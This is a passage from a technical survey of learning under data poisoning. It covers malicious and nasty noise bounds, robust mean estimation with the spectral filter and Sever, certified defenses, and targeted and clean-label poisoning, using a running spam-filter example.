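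Servedio's statement is correct, but a stronger one holds for fixed rules. The newsletter argument puts all the disputed weight on one input and gives a limit of ε/(1+ε) for total error as well. For randomized rules, the exact limit is 2ε/(1+2ε), which follows from setting Blanc's floor, half of η/(1−η), equal to ε and solving for η. Kearns and Li remarked that all their results also hold for randomized rules, but this proof does not carry over, because a coin toss on u and w gives an error of ε/2 on each kind, which passes their test.

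Because learners request each kind of example separately, Kearns and Li could also study learners that see only one kind, such as a filter trained only on legitimate mail. Suppose t rules each reject a different one of t inputs and accept the rest. Whichever rule is the target, the adversary can insert the input that rule rejects as often as each of the others appears, so the learner can't tell which input to reject. For rules that require a combination of conditions on n yes-or-no features, the tolerable noise rate is therefore below ε/(n−1), where ε is the target error. With 101 features and a target error of 5%, this bound is 0.05%, about a hundredth of the general limit.

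### What efficient learners can tolerate

Empirical risk minimization may have to search an enormous number of rules. Kearns and Li showed how hard this can be for rules that require several conditions to hold at once. A polynomial-time learner that outputs such rules and tolerates close to the optimal noise rate would also yield a better approximation for set cover than the best known at the time. Set cover is the problem of covering a collection of items with the choice of sets that has the lowest total weight. Blanc's algorithm faces the same difficulty because it must repeatedly find the rule with the fewest weighted disagreements.

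Kearns and Li also found a way to make any efficient learner tolerate some malicious noise. If the learner needs s honest examples, their method runs it many times, each time on a fresh sample of s examples, then tests the resulting rules on further data and keeps the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. At a noise rate of (ln s)/s, about one sample in s contains no poison, so a small multiple of s runs will probably include one that produces a good rule. For s = 1,000, the tolerable rate is about 0.7%, provided that this is also well below the target error.

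Because s must grow at least in proportion to d/ε, this method tolerates less noise as the class gets richer, even though the theoretical limit stays the same. For some classes, other methods can tolerate much more noise. For example, if the correct label depends only on how many of n features are present, taking a majority vote of the training labels for each possible count tolerates a noise rate of ε/8, which is within a constant factor of the limit.

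Linear separators, which classify inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on, also allow more noise if the honest inputs are well spread out. The usual assumption is a log-concave distribution, such as a bell curve or a uniform distribution over a ball. One early algorithm for separators through the centre of such a distribution tolerated a noise rate of order ε³/log²(n/ε) in n dimensions, which depends on n only through a logarithm. Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2017) raised this to a constant multiple of ε. Servedio considers it quite challenging to improve on the general method for any nontrivial class when nothing is assumed about the distribution.

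### Is nasty noise harder for efficient learners?

With unlimited computing time, empirical risk minimization brings the error down to order η under both malicious and nasty noise. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, found that for polynomial-time learners, how the two compare depends on whether the learner must succeed for every distribution of honest inputs or only for one fixed distribution.

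If a learner must succeed for every distribution, malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent. An efficient learner with error ε under malicious noise at rate η can be turned into an efficient learner with error at most 1.01 × (ε(1−η) + η) under nasty noise at the same rate. At η = 5%, an error of 6% becomes at most 10.8%.

The proof treats a nasty adversary as one that first removes a share η of the honest distribution and then adds the same amount of poison. The remaining honest examples still have correct labels but follow a different distribution. The learner works for every distribution, so it achieves an error of ε on what remains. In the worst case it is wrong about everything the adversary removed, so its error on the original distribution is ε(1−η) + η.

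This covers an oblivious adversary. To cover an adaptive one, Blanc and colleagues use the equivalence that Blanc and Valiant proved, which requires a much larger sample. They also had to find a new way to make failure very unlikely. The usual method trains on several separate parts of the data and tests the resulting rules on another part, but a nasty adversary sees all the parts and can coordinate its changes across them. Blanc and colleagues give an example in which this method fails.

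The extra error is unavoidable for fixed rules because an error of η/(1−η) under malicious noise becomes 2η under nasty noise, apart from the factor of 1.01. Blanc later proved that randomized rules cannot reduce this extra error either.

For a fixed distribution, the first step of the proof fails because a learner designed for one distribution may not work on what remains after the removal. Blanc and colleagues prove that the gap can then be arbitrarily large if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and their existence is a standard assumption in cryptography. For any ratio r, there is a class and a noise rate η for which an efficient algorithm learns to high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy, barely better than guessing, under nasty noise at rate η/r. Both results hold for uniformly distributed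 inputs.

Each rule in this class contains a secret key. On some inputs, the labels are bits of an encoded version of the key, with each bit repeated across many inputs. On the rest, the labels come from a pseudorandom function determined by the key, so they look random to any efficient learner without the key.

A malicious adversary can add an example with the wrong bit, but honest examples with the right bit remain. When the learner sees both values, it knows the adversary has tampered with that bit and treats it as missing. The code lets the learner narrow the key down to a short list even if many bits are missing, and the remaining labels show which candidate is right. A nasty adversary can instead overwrite the honest examples, so the learner can't detect that the bit has changed. Every encoded key contains few enough ones that the adversary can turn them all into zeros. All keys then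 look the same, and the learner cannot predict the remaining labels.

The gap nearly closes for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning their output does not change if someone adds the same input twice with opposite labels. Algorithms that use only correlations between features and labels have this property, because the two examples cancel out. If such an algorithm works efficiently under malicious noise at rate η on a fixed distribution, then for any constant c < 1/2 there is an efficient learner that tolerates nasty noise at rate cη with almost the same error.

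The factor of two arises because a malicious adversary can imitate each nasty replacement with two examples, one that contradicts the honest example and cancels it, and one that is the new poison. Blanc and colleagues prove that the factor cannot be improved, again assuming one-way functions exist.

However, in the class with the secret key, contradictions reveal the tampering, so an algorithm that ignores them tolerates less malicious noise than one that uses them. Blanc and colleagues built that class for the proof, and they leave open whether any natural class behaves the same way.

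## Limiting damage by removing or down-weighting outliers

Learners that must succeed for every distribution of clean data often need an impractical amount of computing. Methods from robust statistics instead rely on clean data being regular in some way, such as having few extreme values. A learner can then discard or down-weight examples that do not fit this pattern, and some of these methods provably limit the damage with a reasonable amount of computing.

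### The mean, the median and the breakdown point

In Huber contamination, named after Peter Huber, who studied it in the 1960s, a share η of the data is poison and the rest is clean. The least-squares shift formula assumes this mixture. The adversary is oblivious and can only add examples.

Suppose 98% of the data are clean and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an adversary places the other 2% at a point t far to the right. The mean of all the data is then 0.02t, so the adversary can move it without limit by increasing t. The median m is the point with half of all the data below it. Only clean data lie below m, so 0.98Φ(m) = 0.5, where Φ(m) is the share of clean data below m. This gives m ≈ 0.026, however far away the outliers are.

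The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of contaminated data that can move it arbitrarily far. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives it as 1/2 for the median and 1/(N+1) for the mean of N observations. A single bad observation can therefore move the mean arbitrarily far.

An estimate can be badly wrong even when the share of corrupted data is below its breakdown point. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, therefore calculate the share of observations an adversary must change to move an estimate by a given amount. For a large normal sample, their formula gives 4% to move the median by 0.1 standard deviations and 34% to move it by one. Their adversary replaces observations instead of adding them, which moves the median about twice as far. Replacing 2% of the data moves it by 0.05 standard deviations.

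Chance also moves the median. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), the median's squared error under Huber contamination is of order σ²(1/n + η²) when η is below 1/5, and no estimator has a better rate. Here σ is the standard deviation. With 1,000 observations, chance typically moves the median by about 0.04, more than the 2% of outliers do. Collecting more data shrinks only the error due to chance.

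### Why separate medians fail in high dimensions

A spam filter may use thousands of features, one for each word. Suppose the clean data have p = 10,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the adversary places 2% of the data at the point where every feature equals 1. The median of each feature then moves by 0.026, which puts the estimated centre 0.026 × √10,000 = 2.6 away from the true one. In the direction of the poison, that is further out than 99% of the clean data. The mean moves by 0.02 × 100 = 2, so using medians gives a slightly larger error than using the mean.

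Discarding distant points does not help either, because the poison is about as far from the centre as typical clean points are. The poison lies exactly 100 away, and a typical clean point lies about √10,000 = 100 away because its deviations on 10,000 features add up. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that most natural extensions of the median have the same problem, with errors that can reach the order of η√p.

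The Tukey median avoids this by using a centre that is close to the median in every direction. For normal data, its error is of order η, whatever the number of features. No estimator can do better, because two normal distributions whose means differ by about η can produce identical contaminated data. However, computing the Tukey median is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

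### The spectral filter

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced a filter that comes close to this accuracy in polynomial time. The filter works because outliers can move the mean far only if many of them lie in roughly the same direction from the centre. If a share η of the data moves the mean by δ, those points lie on average about δ/η from the centre in that direction, which adds about δ²/η to the variance in that direction. In the example, the clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction, but the poison raises it to about 197 in the direction it shifts the mean.

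The filter works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the current points, and find the direction in which their variance is largest (the top eigenvector of the matrix).
2. If that variance is close to what clean data would have, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Remove the points with extreme scores, or reduce their weights, and return to step 1.

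Along the direction found in the example, almost all clean points lie within 4 of the centre and the poison lies at 100, so the filter can easily separate them. When the two overlap, the filter also removes some clean points. One version draws its cutoff at random, so it is more likely to remove points with higher scores. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, with suitably chosen scores, each round removes on average at least as many poisoned points as clean ones, which probably keeps the total loss of clean data to a small multiple of η.

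Some poisoned points always remain after filtering. Outliers scattered in random directions can look just like clean data, but the filter does not need to find them because their effects on the mean largely cancel out.

How accurate the result is depends on what one assumes about the clean data:

| Assumption about the clean data | Error of the estimated mean | Examples needed | At η = 2% and p = 10,000 |
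|---|---|---|---|
| variance 1 in every direction, tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution | η√log(1/η) | p/η² | error 0.04, 25 million examples |
| variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√η | p/η | error 0.14σ, 500,000 examples |

The table omits constants, and it also omits logarithmic factors from the number of examples. The guarantees are called dimension-free because the error does not depend on p, although the number of examples needed does. Both guarantees hold for small enough η against an adversary who sees the whole sample and replaces a fraction η of it. Under the same assumptions, no method can improve on these errors by more than a constant factor.

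An example with η = 0.02 shows where σ√η comes from. If we assume only that the honest data has bounded variance, 2% of it could lie about seven standard deviations out on one side, which would move the true mean by 0.14σ. An adversary could also have planted exactly those points, and the learner cannot distinguish the two cases.

In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) found that a direct implementation of the filter often removed no outliers at all, because the cutoffs in the proof were too conservative. They tuned the cutoff until the filter removed roughly the expected share of the data. In tests with 10% noise and 100 to 400 features, the tuned filter's error was almost the same as that of the mean of the clean points alone. The errors of the ordinary mean, the geometric median and simple pruning by distance all grew with the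 number of features.

They also tried a version of the filter on genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans, which form a rough map of Europe when plotted along their two main directions of variation. When noise was added to the data, the filter recovered most of the map, but it also removed data from some real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset came from Turkey. This kind of filter can therefore discard honest data from small groups, because rare examples are also outliers.

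### Applying the filter to gradients

Training examples affect a model's parameters only through their average gradient, so a robust estimate of a mean can also protect training. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) trains a model in the usual way, then computes the gradient of each example's loss at the final parameters. It applies the spectral filter to these gradients, removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains, repeating the process until the filter removes nothing more. Filtering only after each round of training takes much less computation than filtering at every step.

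Sever's guarantee requires the gradients of the clean examples to have variance at most σ² in every direction, at every parameter setting the learner could reach. Their average must also be within σ√η of the true average gradient. With probability at least 90%, Sever then returns parameters at which the gradient of the clean risk has size at most of order σ√η, plus the tolerance of the training procedure. If the loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downward, the excess risk is at most of order rσ√η, where r is the radius of the permitted parameter region. If the loss also curves upward by at least ξ in every direction, this bound becomes of order ησ²/ξ.

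This is a slower improvement than the η² in the least-squares formula, but Sever's bound holds for any poison. The least-squares formula describes one fixed kind of poison and sets no limit on how far away that poison can be.

The guarantees are weaker for classification. With the hinge loss, which is zero for examples classified correctly by a sufficient margin and rises linearly for the rest, the proven bound on excess loss is of order η^(1/4). When 2% of the data is poisoned (η = 0.02), that is about 0.38, ignoring constants, which is too large to be much use for a spam filter.

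Sever did much better than that in experiments. One experiment used a linear classifier with the hinge loss (a support vector machine), trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron corpus with 5,116 word features. Its test error was 3% on clean data. With 1% poison, the most damaging attack tested raised the error to 7.3% with Sever, and to between 13.4% and 20.5% with the simpler defences. In a drug-design task with 10% poison, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data.

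When the developers ran only two rounds of filtering, one attack with 3% poison raised the error on the email task to 13.5%. Some poisoned emails had no gradient at first and became detectable only after the filter had removed others. With a third round, the error was at most 7.4% on all six attacks that had caused trouble.

These experiments used a simpler procedure than the one the theorem covers. It removed a fixed share of the examples in each round, and the developers set that share using the known amount of poison. Someone with a real dataset would have to guess that amount.

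### What later work adds

Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, correct Sever's estimate of how much data it needs. The corrected amount depends on how far an individual example's gradient can differ from the average, so it can be infinite when the data are unbounded. Their own method estimates the average gradient robustly at each step of training, using a fine grid of parameter settings so that the proof only has to cover the points on the grid. It needs the average loss to be smooth, but not the loss on each example. For convex risks, its excess risk is of order

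D(σ√η + σ√(p/n)),

up to logarithmic factors, where D is the diameter of the parameter region, p is now the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples. They also prove that no learner can do better under these assumptions.

The √(p/n) term is present even without poison. It falls to √η only when n reaches p/η. For the email task at 1% poison, that is about 500,000 emails, more than 100 times as many as the dataset contains, so the theory does not explain why Sever did so well on that task.

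*Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) proposes a filter that needs less computation. It selects examples by their loss during training, which avoids computing a direction of largest variance. The paper's proof assumes that one setting of the parameters has zero gradient on every clean example. Spam data would rarely satisfy this because their labels are inconsistent. Removing high-loss examples was also unreliable in Sever's experiments, because coordinated outliers can have a lower loss than clean data once the model has adapted to them.

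### Calculating the worst case for a given dataset

A developer cannot use a bound with unspecified constants to predict the error on a particular dataset. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, found a way to calculate that error approximately. Their defender discards every example outside a permitted region F, then trains on the rest by empirical risk minimization with a convex loss. The adversary knows the defence and the clean data, and adds ηn examples to the n clean ones, so 30% poison in their experiments means 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, or 23% of the combined dataset.

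The calculation relies on two assumptions. There must be enough data, and enough control of overfitting, for the test loss to be close to the average loss on the clean training data. The filter must also not remove clean examples that matter much to the model. Since losses are never negative, adding the loss on the surviving poison to the clean loss can only increase it. The worst-case test loss is therefore at most about

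M = max over poison in F of min over θ of [clean loss(θ) + η × poison loss(θ)],

where both losses are averages.

M is hard to compute because the adversary can choose any set of permitted points. But letting the adversary choose after seeing the parameters can only help it, so for any θ,

M ≤ U(θ) = clean loss(θ) + η × (highest loss at any permitted point).

If the parameters are fixed, the adversary does best by putting all its examples at the point with the highest loss, which is often easy to find for a linear classifier. The defender can search for the θ that minimizes U. For example, if some model has a clean loss of 0.02 and a loss of at most 0.2 anywhere in F, then 30% poison cannot raise M above 0.08.

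The same search also produces a candidate attack. At each step, it finds the worst permitted point for the current model and then adjusts the model. The points it collects form a poisoned dataset, and training on that dataset gives a lower bound on M. For a convex loss and a fixed region F, the gap between the two bounds shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows. A small gap means the upper bound is close to M, although M may still overstate the true test loss.

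### What the filter knows

Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter that removes examples too far from the centre of their class or too far out along the line between the two class centres. They trained support vector machines on three main datasets: MNIST-1-7 (13,007 images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7), Dogfish (1,800 photographs of dogs and fish) and IMDB (25,000 reviews, with 89,527 distinct words).

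| Dataset | Class centres used by the filter | Added poison | Clean error | Highest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| IMDB | true | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST-1-7 | estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% |

When the filter used the true centres, the upper bounds on the error were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. Real defenders don't know the true centres. When the filter estimated them from the poisoned data, the poison shifted the estimates and therefore the permitted region. The bounds still showed that both image datasets were safe with up to 5% poison, but the filter failed at 30%. A robust estimate of the centres might help, though the theory behind the spectral filter guarantees this only for small shares of poison.

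On the text datasets, the upper bound was far above the best attack found, partly because it was calculated without the restriction that word features must be whole numbers, to keep the calculation manageable. The true worst case for IMDB could therefore be higher than 23%.

The method also requires data known to be clean, so a developer cannot use it to certify a dataset that may already contain poison. Steinhardt and colleagues intended it for comparing defences at the design stage.

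### Why some datasets are easier to defend

The formula for U(θ) suggests that a dataset is easy to defend when both the clean loss and the highest permitted loss are low. The clean loss is low when the two classes are far apart compared with the spread within each class. The highest permitted loss is low when the permitted region is small in the direction the classifier uses. IMDB has many words that barely indicate whether a review is positive. They enlarge the permitted region without moving the classes further apart, which lets the adversary do more damage.

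Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured both quantities in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* and compared them with the damage from the best of several known attacks. The results below are for support vector machines with 3% added poison and no filter. Separation is the distance between the class means along the direction the classifier uses.

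| Dataset | Clean error | Increase from poison (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ width of permitted region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A dataset with a low clean error can still be vulnerable to poisoning. Enron had a far lower clean error than Adult, but its error rose ten times as much under poisoning. For Adult, the two ratios are calculated only on examples that the clean model classifies correctly, because examples it already gets wrong cannot add to the increase. Suya and colleagues proved exactly how the ratios determine the worst case only for a simplified one-dimensional problem, so the evidence for real datasets is mostly correlational.

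Steinhardt and colleagues' filter shrinks the permitted region. On Enron, it raised the ratio of separation to width from 0.01 to 0.11, but the error under attack fell only from 34.8% to 28.8%. When the classes overlap this much, changing the features may help more than tightening the filter.

### What survives an adaptive adversary

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, point out that adversaries can design poison to evade common filters. Results from tests against a fixed list of attacks, including Sever's 7.3% error on Enron, may therefore not hold against other attacks. The theorems for the spectral filter and Sever still apply, because they allow the adversary to choose any poison with full knowledge of the method. Poison can pass these filters, but it can move the mean or the average gradient only by the stated amount.

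The theorems depend on assumptions about the clean data that nobody can fully check when the dataset may be poisoned. They also guarantee less for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. For such losses, Sever's theorem guarantees only that the gradient is small, which can also be true of a poor model, and the upper bound of Steinhardt and colleagues no longer holds.

Even where they apply fully, these guarantees limit only the average loss. In the spam filter example, the supplier's address has 20 poisoned messages and two honest ones. At the least-squares score of 0.91, the gradient with respect to the score is 0.91 for each honest message and −0.09 for each poisoned one. The outlier filter would probably never examine this direction, because the 22 messages together add only about 0.002 to the variance of the gradients. If it did, it would remove the honest messages first, because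 their squared outlier scores would be about 100 times as high. Either way, the supplier's mail would still go to the spam folder.

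## Errors forced on one chosen test input

In the spam filter example, a guarantee protects the supplier only if it covers a single message and holds against an adversary who sees that message before designing the poison for it.

### The game

Chornomaz and colleagues describe the problem as a game:

1. The adversary chooses a distribution of labelled examples.
2. Chance draws n training examples and one test example from that distribution.
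3. The adversary sees all of them and changes up to a share η of the training examples.
4. The learner trains on the changed dataset without knowing the test example.
5. The adversary wins if the resulting model mislabels the test example.

Targeted error is the probability that the adversary forces an error on the chosen test input. It can be close to 100% even if every model the adversary produces is accurate on average across test inputs.

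Gao and colleagues construct such a case. Honest inputs lie evenly along two equal circles, one directly above the other, with positive labels on the upper circle and negative labels on the lower one. The available classifiers are flat boundaries through the point midway between the circles. For a target on the upper circle, the adversary flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted boundary fits all the new labels, so a learner that minimizes training error chooses such a boundary and mislabels the target.

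With a budget of 1%, the two arcs can hold about 0.67% of the data, which leaves some margin for random variation. The tilted boundary misclassifies only that 0.67% of honest inputs. But the adversary can tilt the boundary this way for any target, so targeted error is close to 100%.

This works against any learner that is accurate enough on clean data, because the changed dataset looks exactly like clean data from a slightly different distribution. In experiments on real datasets, Gao and colleagues found that methods with high accuracy on clean data, such as convolutional neural networks, could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. Dropout and L2 regularization, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, did not help.

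Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that targeted error is at most the clean error plus the probability that some permitted corruption changes the prediction. It is also at least as large as each of these two quantities. A learner therefore has to balance accuracy against stability. For example, a filter that calls every message legitimate is perfectly stable, but its clean error equals the fraction of messages that are spam.

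### Budgets that grow more slowly than the data

Gao and colleagues proved that in the realizable case, any class learnable from clean data is also learnable under targeted poisoning if the poison count k grows more slowly than n. The targeted error then goes to zero as n grows.

If the adversary cannot see the learner's random choices, the learner can train on a random subset of √(n/k) examples. With a million examples and k = 100, the subset has 100 examples, and the chance that it contains any poisoned examples is at most 1%.

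An adversary who knows which examples the learner will pick could poison exactly those. To defend against this, the learner can divide the data into about √(nk) parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote. With the same n and k as before, this gives 10,000 parts of 100 examples each, and the poison can reach at most 1% of the parts.

### A constant share of poison when a perfect rule exists

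If the adversary controls a fixed share η of the data, targeted error no longer has to go to zero. Hanneke and colleagues proved that in the realizable case, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension.

Their learner also uses a majority vote, but each part has about 1/(7η) examples regardless of the dataset's size. With a suitable training method, the models' average error without poison is at most 7dη. The probability that a sixth or more of them are wrong about the test input is therefore at most six times as high, or 42dη. Otherwise, fewer than a sixth are wrong without poison, and poison can affect at most another sixth, so no more than a third of the votes are wrong and the majority is still correct.

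This is consistent with the two-circles example. Each model sees so few examples that the learner may not become very accurate on clean data, so it need not follow the poisoned data.

The lower bound uses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. All but one are rare, each making up η/2 of the honest data. If the test input is one of the rare ones, the sample usually contains few enough copies for the adversary to relabel them all. The learner then has no evidence about the input's true label and can only guess. The rare inputs together make up (d−1)η/2 of the data, so the targeted error is of order dη.

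The newsletter argument for average error is similar, but its lower bound does not grow with d, because the adversary must choose one corrupted dataset and divide its budget among the inputs it wants the learner to get wrong. An adversary that targets one chosen test input can use its whole budget on that input.

The majority vote may not be a rule in the class. For linear separators, Hanneke and colleagues also give a learner that always outputs a single separator, but its error bound is of order d³η. They leave open whether the extra factor is necessary.

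### Why deterministic learners fail when labels are noisy

In the agnostic case, an adversary can cause errors even when every example has the same input. Suppose every email is the same newsletter, and each person who labels it calls it spam with probability p. Predicting the next label is like predicting a coin toss after seeing n earlier tosses, some of which the adversary has changed. A learner that knew p would always guess the more likely label and be wrong at most half the time.

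Hanneke and colleagues proved that an adversary can make any deterministic learner wrong almost every time. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts spam after seeing n honest labels, where each label is spam with probability p. If all the labels are legitimate, the learner has to predict legitimate, or it would always be wrong at p = 0. If all the labels are spam, it has to predict spam for the same reason. F(p) is therefore 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, and because it is continuous, it equals 1/2 at some p in between.

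The adversary chooses that value. It can then almost always get whichever prediction it wants by changing at most √(n ln 2n) labels, according to a theorem of Michel Talagrand. It looks at the test label and makes the learner predict the opposite. With a million labels, this takes at most about 3,800 changes, or 0.38% of the data.

So few changes are enough because the majority can be narrow, as with a learner that predicts the majority label. If p = 1/2, the number of spam labels typically differs from 500,000 by only about 500, so the adversary rarely needs to flip more than 2,000 labels to reverse the majority.

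Deterministic learners still have a weaker guarantee. A version of the voting method has an error of at most C times that of the best rule in the class, plus a term of order dη. The constant C must be at least 2, so the bound is useful only if the best rule is quite accurate.

### The poisoned coin

A learner that makes random choices can guarantee a lower excess error, of order √(dη) up to logarithmic factors. To prove that no learner can improve on this, Chornomaz and colleagues start with the same coin, so d = 1. F(p) is now also an average over the learner's random choices.

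1. By changing a share η of the labels on average, the adversary can make labels with spam probability p look like honest labels with probability p−η or p+η. If the test label is spam, it shifts the probability down. Otherwise it shifts it up.

2. The learner's error is then p(1−F(p−η)) + (1−p)F(p+η). At p = 1/2, this is 1/2 plus half the rise in F between p−η and p+η. For other values of p, the excess error is at least half the rise in F over that window.

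3. The learner must also do well without poison. At p = 1/2+√η, its excess error on honest data is 2√η(1−F(p)). To keep this below √η/2, it needs F(p) to be at least 3/4. Similarly, F(p) must be at most 1/4 at p = 1/2−√η.

4. F therefore has to rise by at least 1/2 over a range of width 2√η. About 1/√η windows of width 2η cover this range, so F must rise by at least √η/2 in one of them. The adversary sets p to the middle of that window and forces an excess error of at least √η/4.

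For η = 1%, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and contains ten windows. F must rise by at least 5 percentage points in one of them, though which one depends on the learner, so the excess error is at least 2.5 points.

A learner does best by making its probability of predicting spam rise gradually with p. For example, it can pick about 1/η labels at random and follow their majority. For η = 1%, it picks 100 labels, and the probability that most of them are spam rises from near 0 to near 1 as p goes from about 0.4 to 0.6. On average only one of the 100 is poisoned, and that label changes the result only if the vote is nearly tied. The excess error is therefore of order √η, which matches the lower bound.

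Predicting the majority label among a million would be more accurate on honest data. But F would then rise from near 0 to near 1 within about 0.1 percentage points on either side of p = 1/2, so a tiny shift in p could reverse the prediction.

### From one coin to d coins

Now suppose there are d equally common newsletters, each with its own probability of being called spam. About n/d of the training labels belong to the test newsletter. The adversary can make all ηn of its changes to these labels, corrupting a fraction dη of them. Replacing η with dη in the one-coin bound suggests an excess error of order √(dη).

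This argument leaves out the labels of the other newsletters, which the learner also sees. If all the newsletters had the same spam probability, the learner could pool their labels, and the poison would again be only a share η of the evidence. The adversary has to fix all d probabilities before it knows which newsletter the test will use, so it cannot tailor the other newsletters' probabilities to the target.

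Chornomaz and colleagues solve this by having the adversary draw each probability independently at random, so the other newsletters contain no information about the target. However, the adversary can no longer set p within the window where a particular learner's F rises most, so it must draw from a distribution that is hard for every learner.

For d = 10 and η = 0.001, the adversary can corrupt 1% of the target's labels. In the construction, half the time it draws p from nine evenly spaced values (0.42, 0.44, ..., 0.58), and otherwise it picks 0.41 or 0.59. It shifts the probability by 0.01 toward the wrong answer at the nine inner values and leaves the labels alone at the two outer ones.

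The nine windows join end to end to cover 0.41 to 0.59, so the rises in F across them add up to F(0.59) − F(0.41), wherever F rises within that range. A learner can keep this total small only by making more mistakes at the outer values. Whatever the learner does, its average excess error is at least 2.8 percentage points. An adversary who edits an actual sample may need about twice the budget to reproduce these shifts reliably, which makes the constant in the final bound smaller.

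More data does not solve the problem. Chornomaz and colleagues show that for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which an adversary can force an excess error of order √(dη) for infinitely many sample sizes.

### A learner for any class

Random subsampling works for the coin because a majority vote changes only if the poison affects enough votes. With other hypothesis classes, a few changed examples in a small subsample can completely change the rule a learner picks.

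Chornomaz and colleagues instead use a method from differential privacy. The learner picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to e^(−tL), where L is the rule's training error and t determines how strongly the learner favours accurate rules. Changing a share η of the examples changes L by at most η, so it changes the probability of picking any rule by a factor of at most e^(2tη). Raising t makes the learner more accurate but less stable. With N rules, setting t to √(ln N/η) makes both the instability and the loss of accuracy of order √(η ln N), apart from the usual error due to limited data.

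If the class is infinite, the learner first uses a small random subsample to choose a finite set of representative rules. For d = 10 and η = 0.001, this subsample has 50 examples, few enough that it usually contains no poison. Both this method and the voting method for the realizable case need a value for η, so a developer has to decide in advance how much poison to guard against.

### When the adversary sees the random bits

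Randomness would be less useful if it had to stay secret. Suppose the learner that follows the majority of 100 randomly chosen labels draws them from 10,000. An adversary who can change 1% of the labels, and who knows which 100 the learner will use, can change all of those.

Chornomaz and colleagues show how to turn any learner that needs secret randomness into one that keeps the same guarantee even when the adversary sees its random bits. The new learner draws a single number r between 0 and 1. For each test input, it calculates the probability that the original learner would predict spam, and it predicts spam if r is at most that probability.

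Suppose the original learner would predict spam with probability 60%, and the adversary can move this to between 56% and 64%. If r is below 0.56 or above 0.64, no permitted corruption changes the new learner's prediction, so knowing r does not help the adversary. If the correct label is spam, the adversary can force an error when r is above 0.56, which happens 44% of the time. This is the same as the original learner's error rate under its worst corruption.

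Once r is fixed, the new learner is deterministic, so an adversary could still defeat it almost every time at some value of p. But the adversary has to choose the distribution before the learner draws r, so it cannot aim for that value.

### How large the bounds are

Noisy labels make targeted poisoning much more effective. If some rule labels all honest data correctly, every honest copy of an input has the same label, and the adversary has to overwrite many copies to hide that label. The inputs at risk are then mainly those about as rare as the poisoned examples. If the honest labels for an input are almost evenly split, changing a few can reverse the majority, even when the input is common.

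The table gives the bounds for d = 10 and η = 0.001, with enough data for the lower bounds to apply.

| Case | Proved lower bound | Rate without constants | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| realizable, targeted error | 0.03% | dη = 1% | 42% |
| agnostic, targeted excess error | 0.28% | √(dη) = 10% | none below 100% |

As in the spam filter example, the agnostic upper bound is too large to guarantee anything. The rates are more useful for comparing levels of poison. Reducing the poison share a hundredfold reduces the realizable rate a hundredfold, but the agnostic rate only tenfold.

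### Poison with correct labels

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an adversary who can add any number of examples but must label them correctly. It covers only the realizable case, because it is unclear what a correct label is when no perfect rule exists.

This adversary cannot raise the average error much. With enough honest data, every rule that fits the data has a low error, and adding correct examples only eliminates some of those rules. But with some learners, the adversary can force an error on any chosen input outside the training set. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the correct label is always negative, and each rule labels one interval positive. A learner that labels the longest gap between training examples positive has an average error of about 0.75% with 1,000 uniformly random examples. The adversary can add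 negative examples in the other gaps until the gap around its target is the longest, and the learner then labels the target positive.

A more cautious learner avoids this by labelling positive only the shortest interval that contains all the positive examples. Additional correct examples cannot make it wrong about an input it already gets right. The same approach works for any class of rules that also contains the overlap of any two of its rules, such as rules that require several conditions at once. The learner labels an input positive only if every rule that fits the data does. For d = 10, the bound Blum and colleagues use implies that about 27,600 honest examples are enough to keep the vulnerable share below 1% with 95% probability, however many correct examples the adversary adds.

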